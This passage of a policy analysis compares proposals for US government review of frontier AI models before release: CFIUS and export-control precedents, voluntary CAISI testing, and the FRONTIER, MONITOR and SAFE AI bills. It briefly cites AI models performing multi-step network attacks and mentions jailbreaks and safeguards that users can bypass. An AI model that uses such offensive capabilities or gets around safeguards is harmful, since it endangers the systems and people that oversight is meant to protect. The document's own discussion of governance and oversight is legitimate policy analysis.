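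CFIUS could still use its existing powers over foreign investment in AI companies. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* examined which existing laws could help the government track and license AI development. It listed CFIUS among the "somewhat less promising" options and described CFIUS as unlikely to license models directly. It also identified an indirect use, since CFIUS in effect already licenses foreign investment in companies that develop AI or make its hardware. This helps stop a rival country from buying technology that American regulators would otherwise oversee.

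CFIUS had some experience with this work. FIRRMA was partly a response to a Pentagon report that Chinese investors were taking minority stakes in start-ups working on AI and other important technologies. The institute counted six deals that presidents had blocked since 2012 on CFIUS's recommendation, all involving Chinese investors and three concerning semiconductors.

The 2024 assessment has proved fairly accurate. The institute rated export controls as more promising than CFIUS, and described letters that let the Commerce Department immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about selling chips to China and Russia. When Commerce wanted to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent a letter with much the same effect, and CFIUS played no public part. The institute also concluded that the government could not build a complete oversight system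 from existing laws.

The FRONTIER Act does include one CFIUS-style requirement, the disclosure of ownership. Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department, and privately held ones would have to name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company.

### Intelligence reports and test results

Intelligence agencies can study Norrvik without its help, and may have a file on it before it hears of Harlow. Officials usually can't test Quill until Fennimore gives them access. Nguyen and colleagues point out that developers now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time. The researchers want multi-year agreements that tie the companies' funding of an oversight body to guaranteed access, including to internal models, so that a company can't quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

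Fennimore could check a test result more easily than Norrvik could check an informant's claim, but a test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Nguyen and colleagues write that frontier assessment has no settled science and that testers don't report the uncertainty in their results. Third Way calls a finding that a model is safe "an assessment, not a scientific fact".

Test results can also be dangerous. A CFIUS file might explain why a shareholder is a threat, but a full report on how Quill broke into a controller could help someone else do the same. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They propose keeping ratings unclassified, giving the developer confidential findings, and classifying the details of dangerous abilities. They want the rules for each agreed before the first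 classified finding.

### The precedents people cite

These differences probably help explain why few people explicitly propose copying CFIUS. The Wall Street Journal article *To Regulate AI, Follow the Cfius Model* makes the comparison, but most advocates of review cite bodies that test products or supervise companies. Third Way's examples are cars, medicines and nuclear energy. Rasser reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared a review under study in May 2026 to drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration.

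In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. Review would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of deployment in the United States. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering a similar proposal.

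Nguyen and colleagues think such a body could work, but they worry about industry funding. Credit-rating agencies took money from the companies whose products they rated, and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen and colleagues would let the industry pay for shared testing tools, but not for deciding what counts as safe.

### Rasser, Third Way and Conner on mandatory rules

Rasser wants several things that CFIUS already has, including a statute, a timetable and a range of remedies short of prohibition, though he doesn't mention CFIUS. He argues that Congress must create a credible evaluator, because officials would otherwise impose restrictions on evidence that nobody had checked. He argues that Congress must also create a legal power to act on the evaluator's findings, or officials would keep using emergency laws that don't fit.

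His agency would draw on CAISI's technical staff to run his 30-day pre-release and 72-hour emergency reviews, and the remedy would depend on the problem:

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help for people misusing the model | Conditional release, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk ability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes |
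| An acute national security threat | An emergency order, a classified review and involvement of other agencies |

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, Fable 5 belonged in the first row. Officials could have required a patch while customers kept using the model. The ladder would work less well for open-weight models, since a patch would not reach copies already downloaded.

Critics might say that companies would capture such an agency. Rasser answers that the present arrangement is worse, because a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary led to the June shutdown without independent validation. He would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, fund it with public money instead of industry fees, and require Congress to reauthorise it. His criticism of the present arrangement is persuasive, but he doesn't prove that a new agency would resist pressure from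 its president or the industry.

Rasser also hopes that the United States and allied governments will recognise each other's security evaluations, so that developers do not need a separate review in each country. An existing network of ten governments could be the starting point. Allies have some reason to join because they depend on American models, but since June they have also had reason to be careful about relying on American decisions.

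Third Way wants to require an answer to the question "Is this model safe to release?" before every frontier launch. If the answer were no, the developer could not release the model to the public. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and any decision to block a model would be time-limited and as reversible as possible.

Third Way leaves open whether CAISI or licensed private verifiers should do the vetting. It has doubts about verifiers paid by the developers, but thinks they might be better protected from White House interference. It denies wanting to give the government a standing veto, because it thinks the government already has one. A mandatory system would still include a veto, but whoever used it would have to follow a public procedure.

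Third Way's main evidence of favouritism is that GPT-5.5, which it describes as similar in capability to Fable 5, faced no comparable order. This is suggestive, but officials had a specific report about Fable 5, and Third Way does not identify a similar one about GPT-5.5.

Conner is more concerned with limiting the government than with setting a review period. He accepts that the President may need a temporary power to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos 5 may even have been legitimate. But he wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override the decision. These limits would also apply to open-weight models, regardless of which law the government relied on.

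Section 721 keeps filings confidential and bars courts from reviewing the President's findings. Conner's approach is nearly the opposite, and it better suits a power over domestic companies, especially if officials may have political reasons to use that power. The disclosure rules would need an exception for test results that could help an attacker.

### Ball and Frazier on a voluntary review

*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposes that developers voluntarily give CAISI a new model two or three weeks before general release. Ball and Frazier wrote in early May, a month before the executive order. They want to give defenders time to prepare, so the review wouldn't have to end in a decision to allow or block the model.

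If CAISI found that Quill could attack election systems, it would immediately tell CISA, the cybersecurity agency. CISA could use an existing emergency fund to help local officials find and repair weaknesses if its director judged that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently. Fennimore could still release Quill on the planned day, although two or three weeks might not be long enough for every county to fix its systems.

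Ball and Frazier think developers would agree to voluntary federal tests because no company wants to be known for skipping them just before a wave of cyberattacks. A voluntary system might also help developers avoid a mandatory one.

They doubt that the President could compel such testing under the Defense Production Act, which they see as a law for securing supplies and assessing industrial capacity. CFIUS's powers come from the same act, but from Section 721, which concerns foreign investment. The Institute for Law & AI was more optimistic in 2024, rating the act the most promising existing authority. It also considered some of the public arguments against President Biden's use of the act legally dubious. But Biden used it to make developers report information, which is a smaller step than making them hand over a model for testing.

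Rasser regards June 2026 as proof that the voluntary approach failed. That is partly unfair to Ball and Frazier, because developers did cooperate. The problem arose when the government used other powers afterward. A voluntary scheme would need some limit on those powers, and only Congress could make one that binds the President.

### Stout's warning about gatekeeping

Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, foresaw part of this problem on the day Trump signed the order. In the centre's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), he praises the order for not requiring "a federal permission slip" for every model. But he warns that a voluntary review based on classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later". Officials might use it to pressure developers over lawful content or delay tools that defenders need,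 and the richest companies would cope most easily.

Stout cites the government's attempt to control encryption in the 1990s as a precedent. It tried to do this through export rules and the Clipper Chip, an encryption device designed to let officials read messages. Stout sees the episode as evidence that security rules can protect established companies and slow innovation before anyone admits it.

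Ten days after Stout's warning, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. By 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as a de facto approval system in which nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. These events support Stout's concern about leverage, though the government relied mainly on export controls rather than the order's review process.

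Stout also questions whether reviewing each release makes sense, because models seem to get better at finding software flaws gradually. But small improvements can matter a lot near a threshold. Ball and Frazier cite a British government test in which Anthropic's Mythos could complete a 32-step attack on a company's network with some reliability. A model that gets stuck at step 30 may not help an unskilled attacker much, but a slightly better one could complete the attack. This supports reviewing models that might cross such a threshold, but not every minor update.

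### The bills in Congress

Proposals for a government review office are older than the June order. In 2024 the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* would have set one up in the Commerce Department. By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three more ambitious plans. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would create a regulator in Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The plans divide the work differently:

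| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government standards |
| How officials can block a model | Emergency order (July version) | Refuse approval | Commerce Secretary stops the release |

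The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no waiting period for an ordinary release. A developer would have to publish a report on the model's risks no later than the model itself. A verifier's urgent report to the Commerce Secretary could lead to an emergency order, according to Lori Trahan's office (2026). Third Way objects that nobody would have to decide before release whether to block the model. Like CFIUS's rules for most deals, the bill would let companies go ahead at their own risk, which suits open-weight models badly.

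The July text also lets the regulator raise the bill's computing threshold of 10^26 operations, but not lower it. If more efficient models fell below the threshold, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

Opinion of the bill changed quickly. When its sponsors introduced it, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to *What They're Saying*, a collection of favourable comments from Lori Trahan's office. In December, Hashim and colleagues judged the revised version the least prescriptive of the three.

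The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, is the closest of the three to full licensing. In September, Schiff (2026) had favoured a legal requirement to put truly independent monitors inside AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Hashim and colleagues give no review period for MONITOR or the SAFE AI Act. A deadline matters most under MONITOR, because without one officials could hold back a model by not answering.

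Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Officials would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. They could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, which might in effect ban fully automated AI research. Sara Jacobs's office says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the bill would also include civil penalties and an emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

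That emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, officials could stop a model without the testing system meant to inform their decision, the combination Rasser warns against. At the pace of early 2026, one developer could release about a dozen models before the system was ready.

The FRONTIER Act might not be faster. Its July text gives the regulator 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers. The largest developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If the regulator took the full 180 days, the process would also take about 18 months.

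Senators were negotiating another bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block unsafe models. A company could challenge a decision in federal court. Unlike the other three bills, the Senate draft would override state AI laws.

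Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. If Hashim is right, the draft fits poorly with Anthropic's statement in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

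Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will need to be reintroduced. The SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three with a formal Republican sponsor in early December.
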